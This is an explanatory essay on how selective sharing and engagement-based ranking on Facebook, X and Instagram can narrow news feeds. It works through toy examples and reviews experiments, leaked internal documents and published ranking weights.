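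Green and colleagues compared what people saw on Facebook with what they did there. Shares and reactions, such as likes, were more extreme than clicks, and views were the least extreme. Selective sharing would produce this pattern. Suppose 600 conservatives and 400 liberals see a story that favours the right, and 2% of the conservatives and 1% of the liberals share it. That makes 12 conservatives and four liberals, so conservatives are 60% of the people who saw the story but 75% of those who shared it. If both groups had shared at the same rate, conservatives would have been 60% of those who shared it too.

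Some of the extra spread could come from the random noise that Facebook adds to its counts to protect privacy, which matters more for small numbers. Green and colleagues limited this by keeping only links with at least 1,000 shares, 5,000 clicks and 10,000 views. Views, like shares, were more divided by story than by outlet, so the separation extended to the people who saw the links. The data can't show how much of this came from Facebook's ranking, but Green and colleagues think it very unlikely that stories would reach such unusual audiences unless users were deliberately passing them on.

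"Curation Bubbles" argues that such bubbles reflect democracy more than they threaten it. People who share political news, on this view, are expressing who they are and pursuing their interests, as citizens are entitled to do. The paper also cites a long-standing trade-off between hearing opposing views and taking part in politics, and argues that one-sided reading isn't obviously a problem to solve. This argument is strongest for the people who share. Most of their followers rarely share political news, and although they chose whom to follow, they can't easily tell what those accounts leave out. A conservative who sees only the *Journal*'s opinion pieces, for example, may believe she knows what the newspaper is reporting.

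### What happened when Facebook removed reshared posts

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, tested whether sharing determines what followers receive. For three months during the 2020 American election, Facebook removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of users who had agreed to take part.

These users saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less overall, and clicked on partisan news less often. In an interview with Matt Grossmann, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (2023), Andrew Guess said that most of the political news in people's Facebook feeds came from reshares. What other users chose to pass on therefore strongly influenced the political news people received. However, that news was only a small part of the feed, and Guess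 said that content from untrustworthy sources normally made up less than 3%.

The experiment found no significant effect on political polarization or on any individual political attitude it measured. This is good evidence against the idea that reshares quickly change the opinions of the people who see them, at least during an American presidential campaign. The result also fits earlier survey data from 2016, cited in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, that showed no clear relation between Facebook use and false political beliefs.

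A null result over three months can't rule out slower effects. Guess pointed out that some participants had used Facebook, which had existed since 2004, for more than a decade. Opinions formed over those years might not fade in three months, even if reshares had helped to form them. Participants also still got news from television, other websites and conversation. An effect could be real but too small for the experiment to detect.

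The experiment also changed only the participants' own feeds. Their friends still saw reshared posts and could talk about them, and publishers still had a reason to write stories that people would share. Removing reshares for everyone could have different effects, which an experiment on separate individuals can't measure.

For selective sharing, the biggest limitation is that Facebook removed reshares from both sides. This changed how much shared news people received, and the experiment wasn't designed to test the effect of a more balanced mix of the same amount. Nyhan and colleagues came closer by showing people less from like-minded sources, and they also found no measurable effect on attitudes. But their experiment ran on the same platform during the same election and also lasted three months, so it was similarly limited in detecting slow effects and effects that spread between people.

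Removing reshares made participants worse at identifying recent news events, although Guess and colleagues are unsure how far this would apply to all Facebook users. Guess explained that reshares carried some misleading stories but more news from trustworthy sources, so people without them missed more accurate information than false information.

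## How a system that learns from shares can narrow what it shows

A recommender trained on people's shares may narrow a user's feed a little, a lot or not at all, depending on how it turns shares into space in the feed. Outsiders rarely know how a particular recommender was trained, but a worked example can show how much the method matters.

### The ranking score

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the formula for ranking tweets that Twitter published in 2023. It multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight that engineers have set, then adds up the results:

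score = w₁ × P(share) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(like) + …

The share prediction is one term among several. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists 15 predictions in newer code from the same platform. They include reposting, quoting and sharing, as well as negatively weighted actions such as blocking the author.

Suppose a woman clicks on 10% of the stories she sees from each side, but shares 3% of congenial stories and 1% of uncongenial ones, so her share-rate ratio, k, is 3. If the recommender gives a click a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 10, a congenial story scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and an uncongenial one scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If both actions have a weight of 1, the scores are 0.13 and 0.11. In both cases the whole difference comes from her shares, because she clicks on the two sides at the same rate.

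A tweet's reach depends on how users respond to it as well as on its score. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but Narayanan warns that their reach could have grown by more or less than that.

### From shares to space in the feed

Suppose the recommender fills each new feed using only the woman's shares, so that the effect of sharing is isolated. Each feed has 200 stories, and the first has 100 from each side. From the first feed, she shares three congenial stories and one uncongenial one. Her share rates never change. The table shows how much of her feed is congenial under three methods of filling it.

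| Round | Space in proportion to number of shares | Space in proportion to share rates | Only the highest-scoring stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 96% | 75% | 100% |

A k of 3 keeps the arithmetic simple, but most of the experiments on American news support a lower k, between 1 and 2. With a k of 2, the congenial part of the feed would rise to 67%, then 80%, then 89% if the system allotted space by the number of shares. If it allotted space by share rate, the congenial part would rise to 67% and stay there.

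### Counting shares without counting impressions

The feed keeps narrowing when the recommender allocates space in proportion to the number of shares. After the first round, the woman sees 150 congenial stories and 50 uncongenial ones, and shares an average of 4.5 and 0.5. Only a factor of three in this nine-to-one ratio comes from her choices. The other factor of three comes from the mix of stories she was shown, but the recommender treats the whole ratio as her preference. The ratio of congenial to uncongenial stories in the feed therefore triples every round. Even with a k of 1.1, the feed would be 96% congenial after about 35 rounds.

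*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studied this kind of mistake in a simulation. Its 100 simulated users had fixed preferences and chose from a growing stock of items, with help from one of several recommenders. When a recommender trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, but the effect soon faded. When it retrained after every round on data it had helped create, their choices became more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, and the extra similarity didn't make the choices more useful to them. This happened with every recommender except one that made random suggestions.

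*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives an example of how recommendations can narrow. One person likes drama and horror films, and another likes drama and science fiction. A recommender happens to suggest dramas to both, and both rate them highly. It then suggests more dramas, which also get high ratings, and never collects data showing that their tastes differ.

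Neither simulation involved politics, and users can become more alike without becoming more partisan. If a recommender treated all its users as one group, the same process could push people in both parties towards the same popular stories. It would separate the parties only if the recommender learned mainly from each user's own history or from people on the same side.

How much a real platform makes this mistake depends on how its engineers handle stories that people didn't share. A list of the most-shared stories is vulnerable because it ignores how many people saw each one. A system that predicts the probability of a share each time a story appears is much less vulnerable, because it also learns from the times people saw a story and didn't share it.

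### Correcting for what people saw

Dividing shares by impressions stops the feed from narrowing further. In the second round, the woman shares 4.5 of 150 congenial stories and 0.5 of 50 uncongenial ones. Her share rates are still 3% and 1%, so the recommender keeps the feed at three to one.

A more general method, *inverse propensity weighting*, divides each recorded share by the probability that the recommender would show that story. In the example, each place in the feed had a 0.75 probability of going to a congenial story and a 0.25 probability of going to an uncongenial one. The 4.5 congenial shares count as 6 and the 0.5 uncongenial shares count as 2, which again gives a ratio of three to one. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make choices more useful and users less alike.

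This correction becomes unreliable as the feed narrows. When 96% of the feed is congenial, a single uncongenial share counts as about 28, so one accidental tap can greatly change the estimate. If the recommender never shows uncongenial stories, it has no shares of them to reweight. Krauth and colleagues note that the standard method also fails when a recommender can show each item to a user only once, as is often the case in news feeds. Their alternative adjusts for the recommender's predictions of what users like, because past behaviour affects future recommendations only through those predictions. Engineers can apply it by changing how much each record counts in training. In simulations, it gave better predictions than earlier corrections.

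All of these methods give a better estimate of what the woman would share, but the goal is still to show her what she would share. She clicks equally on stories from both sides, so a recommender trained on her clicks would leave the feed at half and half. One trained on her shares would make it 75% congenial, even with a perfect correction for exposure.

### Showing only the highest-scoring stories

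Giving each side space in proportion to its share rate is a fairly gentle rule. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, a 2026 study of X, uses a similar rule in its simulation, giving each tweet exposures in proportion to its score, up to 50,000. But when a recommender fills one person's feed, it usually picks the stories with the highest scores.

In the example, the predicted share rate is 3% for every congenial story and 1% for every uncongenial one. If at least 200 congenial stories are available, they fill the next feed. A k of 1.01 would have the same result, because the recommender uses only the order of the scores. Correcting for exposure makes no difference, since the predictions are already accurate. After that, the woman sees no uncongenial stories, so the recommender can't detect a change in how often she would share them.

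Real feeds are less extreme than this example because stories differ in many ways besides politics, but the example shows that a feed can narrow sharply without any feedback loop. If a platform's ranking model already accounts for impressions, a single round of ranking may matter more than slow compounding over many rounds.

### A balanced feed with one-sided shares

Suppose the platform now requires the woman's feed to be 60% congenial and 40% uncongenial. She sees 120 congenial stories and 80 uncongenial ones, and shares an average of 3.6 and 0.8 of them, respectively. Her followers therefore get a mix from her that is 4.5 to 1, or 82%, congenial. A report on the diversity of her feed would correctly give the figure as 60%, but it would not cover what she passes on.

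If her followers' feeds have the same rule, the platform can compensate by adding uncongenial stories from elsewhere. It can't do this for stories she sends in private messages or posts on another site. Her followers may also pay more attention to a story from her than to one the software adds.

The mismatch would be larger if the rule counted outlets instead of stories. The recommender could choose the 80 stories from opposing outlets that the woman is most likely to share. If half of those favoured her side, as can happen in a curation bubble, her feed would contain 160 congenial stories and 40 uncongenial ones. Her shares would then be 92% congenial, a ratio of 12 to 1, while the feed would still be 60 to 40 when measured by outlet.

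Measuring variety only at the end of a simulation can also mislead. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated recommenders using records of Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020 and music listening on Last.fm from 2006 to 2008. They varied how often users followed recommendations instead of choosing for themselves. At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often could have more varied consumption. But with that rate held constant, each user's variety fell over time with every recommender.

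A platform that compared heavy and light users on a single day could therefore conclude that its recommender broadens people's choices, even while everyone's choices were narrowing. But Barlacchi and colleagues had no news data, and part of the decline may come from how they modelled people's own choices. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options were things they had often chosen before.

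### Sharing also changes whom people follow

The example has so far treated the woman's followers as fixed, but sharing also affects who follows whom, because people often discover accounts through reposts. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested this on a simulated platform with 500 users. A language model played each user, using a biography drawn from an American election survey. Users could write posts about news headlines, repost other people's posts and follow each other.

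The users formed strongly partisan networks. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with an index that runs from −1, when people follow only their own side, to 1, when they follow only the other side. The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 92% of follows were within the same side.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that one-sided networks can form without a recommendation algorithm, but their basic platform had a simple one. Each feed held five posts from accounts the user followed and five widely reposted posts from other accounts. A second version, which showed the posts from other accounts in chronological order, is better evidence for their conclusion. The most popular account then had an average of 56 followers instead of 203, but the network was no less partisan. Ranking by reposts explained much of the inequality between accounts in this simulation, but not the political separation.

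Adding more posts from the other side had little effect either, because users still engaged mainly with their own side. The most effective change favoured posts that scored highly for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. It moved the index to −0.74, but about 87% of follows were still within the same side. Showing people a balanced feed may therefore do little to change the follow network through which their shares spread.

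The 2026 simulation study *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* is more favourable to chronological feeds. In its simulations, a chronological feed diversified users' attention about ten times as much as interventions that target behaviour, such as prompts to think about accuracy. Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user, although they rose in about a third of the simulations. The two results are compatible, since people can spread their attention more widely and still follow their own side.

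Language models may exaggerate the separation by reproducing partisan stereotypes. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from two other language models, but those could share this fault. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) offers some support for the general method. In its simulation of 13,835 users, adding verified news to feeds had an effect in the same direction as in a study of real people. That comparison didn't test how people choose whom to follow.

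### Learning from the heaviest sharers

Recommenders also learn about each user from other people. Suppose 100 people on the same side all have balanced feeds. Ten of them share 100 stories each, with nine congenial stories for every uncongenial one. The other 90 share two stories each, and together they share three congenial stories for every two uncongenial ones.

| | Congenial shares | Uncongenial shares | Ratio |
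|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heavy sharers | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 |
| 90 light sharers | 108 | 72 | 1.5 to 1 |
| All 100 people | 1,008 | 172 | 5.9 to 1 |

A recommender that pooled these shares would learn a ratio of 5.9 to 1, although nine out of ten people share at 1.5 to 1. If it filled everyone's feed in that proportion, the light sharers would see 85% congenial stories. Dividing shares by impressions might not help if the recommender used one average share rate for the whole group, because the heavy sharers would still dominate that average. Giving each person equal weight would lower the ratio to 1.7 to 1.

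D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested a similar process with real people. They first showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Participants clicked on one article, then said whether they would like or share it. Those on the far left said yes about 50% of the time, those on the far right about 47%, and everyone else 30% to 40%.

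The researchers then recruited 1,534 people and let each person's choices change the list that later participants saw. One version ranked articles by clicks and gave everyone the same list. The other gave separate lists to participants on the left, in the centre and on the right. In that version, an article got one point if someone only clicked on it and 101 points if they also said they would like or share it.

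In the second version, people clicked on articles that matched their own position 13% more often. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on the most extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist articles. Far-right articles moved from an average position of 7.7 on the shared list to 3.2 on the list for right-leaning participants. People in the centre showed no significant change.

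This is direct evidence that the loop can work with human users, and it shows why the effect can be modest. The ranking used raw totals, which compound in the worked example, but an article was only about 9% more likely to get a click than an identical one placed just below it. At that rate, the top article of ten gets about 2.2 times as many clicks as the bottom one, a far smaller advantage than filling the whole feed.

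The experiment changed personalisation at the same time as the reward for likes and shares, so it can't show how much each contributed. In the researchers' simulations, personalisation had the larger effect on the gap between left and right. D'Ignazi and colleagues also combined likes with shares and asked people what they would do, so the 13% isn't an estimate for sharing alone.

Pooling everyone's data would prevent separate lists from drifting apart, but someone would still have to decide whose behaviour counts. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, found that language models can drift apart in the same way. They trained copies of a model on simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic or 90% Republican, then compared their answers to survey questions that were not in the training data. In a small test with one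 model, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, but on only 3.8% when both learned from feedback that represented the whole survey population.

The survey provided a description of the population, but a platform's records of shares do not. Törnberg and colleagues warn against letting the users who provide the most feedback set the common target. In the example of 100 people, those users would be the ten heavy sharers.

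### If exposure changes what people want

The woman's share rates stayed the same throughout the example, but seeing more stories from one side might change them. If her k rose from 3 to 3.5 and then to 4, her feed would go from 75% to 78% and then 80% congenial, even if the recommender corrected perfectly for exposure, because her sharing had changed.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when such changes can run away. In their simplest model, a person's interest in an item, μ, changes each time she sees it:

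μ after = (1 + g) × μ before + b

Here b is a constant drift and g is the strength of reinforcement. If g is positive, interest generally grows without limit. With g = 0.1, b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, it reaches 6.7 after 20 exposures. If g is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/g. With g = −0.1 and b = 0.05, it settles at 0.5 wherever it starts.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated recommenders that chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. For most of the items that came to dominate, a click increased the user's interest and ignoring the item reduced it. Every recommender except a random one soon concentrated on the five items that gained the most interest this way. More accurate recommenders generally narrowed their choices faster, so better predictions would not solve the problem.

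A steady supply of new items can prevent runaway interest because the recommender doesn't have to keep showing the same ones. This may not protect news, even though Raza and Ding note that thousands of stories can arrive in an hour. An "item" in the model can also be a category, such as stories that favour Democrats, and the recommender can keep showing that category after individual stories about a Democratic victory expire.

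Feedback can also correct mistakes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes feedback loops that change a user's opinions from those that update the software's record of her interests. In its simulations, the first kind led to polarised opinions, while the second gradually removed errors from the record. More data would help correct a recommender's wrong estimates of the woman's share rates, but it wouldn't undo any change in her tastes.

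One proposal is to predict such changes before releasing a recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to estimate how a system would shift people's preferences and to penalise it for shifts outside a range considered safe. In simulations, penalised systems stayed much closer to that range. But nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method has to infer them from behaviour. If that behaviour is sharing, a change in someone's audience could look like a change in her tastes.

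There is little evidence that political tastes change this quickly. The three-month Facebook experiments in 2020 found no measurable effect on political attitudes, though they didn't measure whether k changed.

### What could weaken or reverse the narrowing

Exploration, or showing some stories that the recommender wouldn't otherwise choose, limits how narrow a feed can become. Suppose 20% of the woman's feed is always random and balanced. A recommender that fills the rest with the highest-scoring stories makes her feed 90% congenial instead of 100%. One that follows the number of shares settles at about 86%. Exploration also keeps providing evidence about uncongenial stories, and *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues that varied content can improve learning when the software is unsure what a user will engage with. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, however, small amounts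 of randomness sped up the narrowing by uncovering the items that reinforced interest fastest, while larger amounts slowed it down.

People may also tire of congenial news (satiation). If the woman became less willing to share congenial stories as they filled her feed, her k would fall. If the feed allots space according to the number of shares, it stops narrowing once k reaches 1 and becomes more balanced if k falls further. This can happen only if the recommender is able to respond to the change in her sharing. According to PPC Land, X's newer code scores each post without reference to the others in the same batch, so a tenth story on the same theme doesn't lose points because of the other nine. Any adjustment for boredom must come from the user's recent history or from another step.

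Politics may also have only a weak influence on sharing. People share stories because of the subject, the writing or the friend who posted them, and these can matter more than slant. Suppose half of the candidate stories come from each side, and the recommender shows the 10% with the highest predicted share rates. The table gives the proportion of the feed that is congenial if share rates on each side follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The typical variation is one standard deviation on that scale.

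| Typical variation among stories on the same side | k = 3 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2.7 | 89% | 67% |
| By a factor of 7.4 | 73% | 59% |

With a k of 1.5, which is within the range that experiments support, the feed leans towards the woman's side but still includes plenty from the other. The effect would be even smaller if the score gave substantial weight to actions such as clicks, which she divides equally between the two sides.

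The feed could instead shift toward uncongenial stories for someone who mostly shares stories to attack them. If she shared 3% of uncongenial stories and 1% of congenial ones, a recommender that repeatedly adjusted her feed in proportion to her shares would cut the congenial part from 50% to 25%, then 10%, then 4%. Few people seem to share this way, since most shares of content from the other side in the Twitter data from 2016 to 2019 carried no negative comment. But the effect could matter for a small group of very active users, and a recommender that pooled their shares with everyone else's could spread the stories they attack to people who had shown no interest in them.

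## What platforms that rank by predicted sharing have shown

Facebook, X and Instagram predict how likely a user is to share a post and use the prediction to rank it. Outsiders have learned something about the results from leaked Facebook documents, X's published code, and experiments that compared ranked feeds with chronological ones. Most of this evidence is about engagement as a whole, including likes, replies and clicks, rather than shares specifically.

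### Facebook's points for resharing

In January 2018, Facebook began ranking posts to increase what it called "meaningful social interactions". According to Gizmodo, which published some of the company's internal documents, Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to put personal connections ahead of viral news and videos.

Facebook measured these interactions in points, according to internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal (2021). A like was worth one point, a reshare without added text five, and a significant comment or reshare 30. The staff who chose the values had little more than a month, according to an internal note quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT. They surveyed tens of thousands of users and studied the company's data, but also relied on trial and error.

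A reshare earned the same points whether the person liked the post or hated it. Later in 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed list of things that white people say. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching people.

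Political parties had similar complaints. In a 2019 internal report, Facebook researchers wrote that parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India felt the News Feed change had forced them to be more negative, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, the Journal reported. In other internal memos, Facebook staff warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

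Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that ranking changes were not the cause of the world's divisions, according to News Media Alliance's *The Facebook Files Reveal Direct Knowledge of Harmful Policies and Practices*. A spokeswoman told CNN that much research inside and outside the company had led to the change, and that Facebook had tested several versions before launching it.

Parties and publishers can see which of their posts do well, so their complaints are reasonable evidence that the incentives changed. But they also had a motive to blame Facebook for their own choices. Negativity is also different from one-sidedness, because an angry argument can draw people with opposing views to the same post, as seems to have happened with BuzzFeed's list.

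### Predicting the next reshare

Facebook also ranked posts using a model called "Downstream Share MSI" (MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions"), which boosted posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare.

Such a model could magnify selective sharing, because one-sidedness multiplies each time people pass stories on. Suppose a woman has a balanced feed, she and all her friends are on the same side, and each of them has a k of 2. A recommender that ranked by her own shares would learn a ratio of two to one, but one that ranked by her friends' reshares of what she passed on would learn four to one.

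Nobody has published evidence that Facebook's model had this political effect. The company was worried about misinformation. An undated internal planning document shows that Facebook had already removed the model's influence on posts that its software classified as civic or health content. The document proposes doing the same for all content, because the software missed many civic posts in countries that Facebook considered at risk. It also proposes showing fewer posts that had already passed through two or more reshares. It describes both measures as having "proven effects" on misinformation, but such effects don't show whether people's feeds became more politically mixed.

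Zuckerberg resisted some of the fixes that staff suggested because he worried they would reduce engagement, according to the Journal's report. The company went further after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. According to a later Journal article quoted by Election Law Blog, it cut back political content more than almost anyone outside the company knew, but backed away from ending all recommendations of it.

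In January 2025, Meta (formerly Facebook) announced that it would again treat political posts from accounts people follow much like other posts. As of March 2026, Meta's public description of the feed includes sharing a post among the actions that inform its predictions. The description doesn't give the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a predicted share now counts or whether Facebook still predicts later reshares.

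### The weights in X's code

Twitter's 2023 formula predicted ten types of engagement, only one of which, retweeting, was a form of sharing. In the table published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5.

The current system is very different. X (2026) describes it as a model that is derived from xAI's language model, Grok, and ranks posts from accounts the user follows together with posts from strangers. *X just open sourced its algorithm* explains that the code released in May 2026 had separate predictions for reposting, quoting, using the share button, sending a post in a direct message and copying its link. The release still did not include the model's weights.

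X published its ranking weights in August. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists a weight of 20 for copying a link, 5 for sending a direct message or quoting, 2 for using the share button and 1 for reposting. The weights for reposts and likes (0.5) were unchanged from 2023. The weight for a reply had fallen to 5, although it could be 20 on a mutual follower's original post.

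*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular user will take each action, and that they partly compensate for how rare some actions are. A weight of 20 has little effect if the user almost never copies links, so the many people who took the numbers to mean that one copied link was worth 40 likes were wrong.

The table applies the August weights to two stories that differ only in how likely a user is to share them. The user's k is 2 for every form of sharing. The chances of sharing are invented, because X published its weights but not its predictions for real users.

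| Action | Weight | Chance, congenial story | Chance, uncongenial story | Points, congenial | Points, uncongenial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 4% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Direct message | 5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
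| Total | | | | 0.120 | 0.1025 |

The user is twice as likely to share the congenial story, but it scores only 17% higher. Most of that difference comes from copied links. Suppose the available stories are split evenly between the two sides, scores on the same side typically vary by a factor of 2.7, and the feed takes the top 10%. About 57% of the feed would be congenial, compared with 78% if X ranked by shares alone. Different probabilities for each action would change these figures, but other actions will usually dilute the effect of selective sharing if they are less one-sided than sharing.

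When someone reposts a story, the code also multiplies its score in followers' feeds by 0.75, the same discount it applies to posts from strangers. A later step penalises posts that are too similar to others in the feed. That might limit repetition, but two stories with the same slant on different subjects may not count as similar.

X keeps changing the weights in its ranking. By early December 2026, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708, while a copied link still had a weight of 20, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. X had also begun to look up labels for posts that push people to share them. A labelled post is supposed to get no points for predicted shares, but the final setting that would turn this on isn't in the public code.

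Mick also found a penalty that X had built but not switched on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than seven reposts for every 100 likes. X's code calls this "negativity", apparently because people may be sharing a post to criticise it when it has many reposts and few likes. Such a rule would address one weakness of shares as a signal, but it could also penalise serious news that people think others should see but don't want to "like".

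Published code can reveal only some of an algorithm's political effects. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the 2026 code less transparent than it may appear. The 2023 code contained visible measurements for Republican and Democratic accounts, whereas researchers have to measure a trained model's political leanings from the posts it selects.

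### Sends on Instagram

Instagram also gives weight to private sharing. Its head, Adam Mosseri, has called "sends per reach" one of the most important ranking signals, according to Search Engine Journal's *Instagram Algorithm Shift*. This is the number of people who send a post to friends in direct messages, divided by the number who see it. In another answer, quoted by Social Media Today, he said that in his experience it correlated with a post's overall reach more strongly than anything else did. That correlation doesn't show how heavily the formula weights sends, since a popular post may do well on many measures at once.

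Meta's official page on the Instagram feed, updated on 29 June 2026, lists the chance that a user will send a post in a direct message as one of the significant predictions, according to RecurPost. It doesn't rank that prediction above the others.

Sends per reach is a share rate, so it accounts for how many people saw a story. It can still mislead if the platform combines everyone's behaviour into one rate. Suppose people on the left send 3% of the left-leaning stories they see and people on the right send 1%. If Instagram shows such a story to 500 people on each side, 20 of them send it, a rate of 2%. If it shows the story to 900 people on the left and 100 on the right, 28 send it, a rate of 2.8%. A system that maximised this rate would therefore show the story mostly to people on the left.

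Instagram's reliance on sends could narrow feeds less than ranking by public shares would if people send friends a more balanced mix of news than they post. If the mix they send is less balanced, it could narrow feeds more.

### Engagement ranking and what people say they want

The largest test of Twitter's ranking began in 2016, when the company introduced its ranked feed and kept a random group of users on the chronological one. Huszár and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Twitter, used this group of nearly two million active accounts in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*. In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking spread tweets from the mainstream right further than tweets from the mainstream left. They found no evidence that it favoured extreme parties over moderate ones. The study measured how far tweets travelled across the platform, so it doesn't show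 how one-sided each person's feed was. Twitter has since changed its owner and its ranking system.

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

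Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained more partisan tweets and more hostility towards the reader's opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Its political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Participants liked the ranked feed slightly better overall (by 0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). Ranking by predicted engagement therefore did a poor job of selecting the political tweets people wanted.

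Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Milli and colleagues warn that ranking tweets by what people say they want could increase their exposure to views they already hold.

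This warning applies to any plan to replace shares with surveys. What people say they want to see may be more thoughtful than what they share and still favour their own side. In Milli and colleagues' data, the problem largely went away when they broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing those without hostility to political opponents, instead of choosing at random.

The third feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's own ranking had picked. Those 20 may have included few polite tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

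### Turning X's ranking on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether ranking changes people's views. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand.

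The effects depended on which feed people had started with. Among those who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the change. Switching in the other direction had no clear effect on opinions, and neither switch changed people's party or their hostility to the other party.

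Some participants let the researchers record the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The ranked feed had more politics in it, with posts 2.9 percentage points more likely to be conservative and 1.0 point more likely to be liberal. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the ranked feed, compared with 21.5% in the other feed, while the share from news organisations was 11.3%, compared with 26.7%.

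For Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in the ranked feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. For Republicans and independents, whom the researchers grouped together, the figures were 54.2% and 52.4%. Ranking slightly raised the share of conservative posts that Democrats saw, so it didn't only narrow their feeds. However, it promoted activists from each group's own side more strongly.

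Ranking also changed whom people followed. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists. If they had gone back to a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the ranking off did little, both in this experiment and in the 2020 Facebook studies, perhaps because people already followed accounts that the recommender had shown them.

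Another explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who keep the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits and still found a difference, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. The direction of the effect may also be specific to X under its current owner, so another platform might shift its users' opinions to the left or not at all.

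### Separating shares from replies and likes

All of these comparisons are of the whole ranking system turned on or off. In the X experiment, posts in the ranked feed had an average of 1,836 reposts, compared with 453 in the chronological feed, but they also had about five times as many likes and comments. The ranking may have chosen them for their predicted reposts, likes or comments, or for something else correlated with popularity.

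Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, came closer by looking at each action separately. They recorded the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to judge which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, each post expressed. They then compared these values with the ones users said they held, on a scale from 1 (the same ranking) to −1 (the exact reverse).

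| Posts | Match with Democrats' values | Match with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts that ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People reposted what fitted their values and often replied to what didn't. X's ranking promoted posts that fitted users' values poorly, especially for Democrats. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people argue with posts they dislike, and that X then shows them more such posts because it weights replies heavily.

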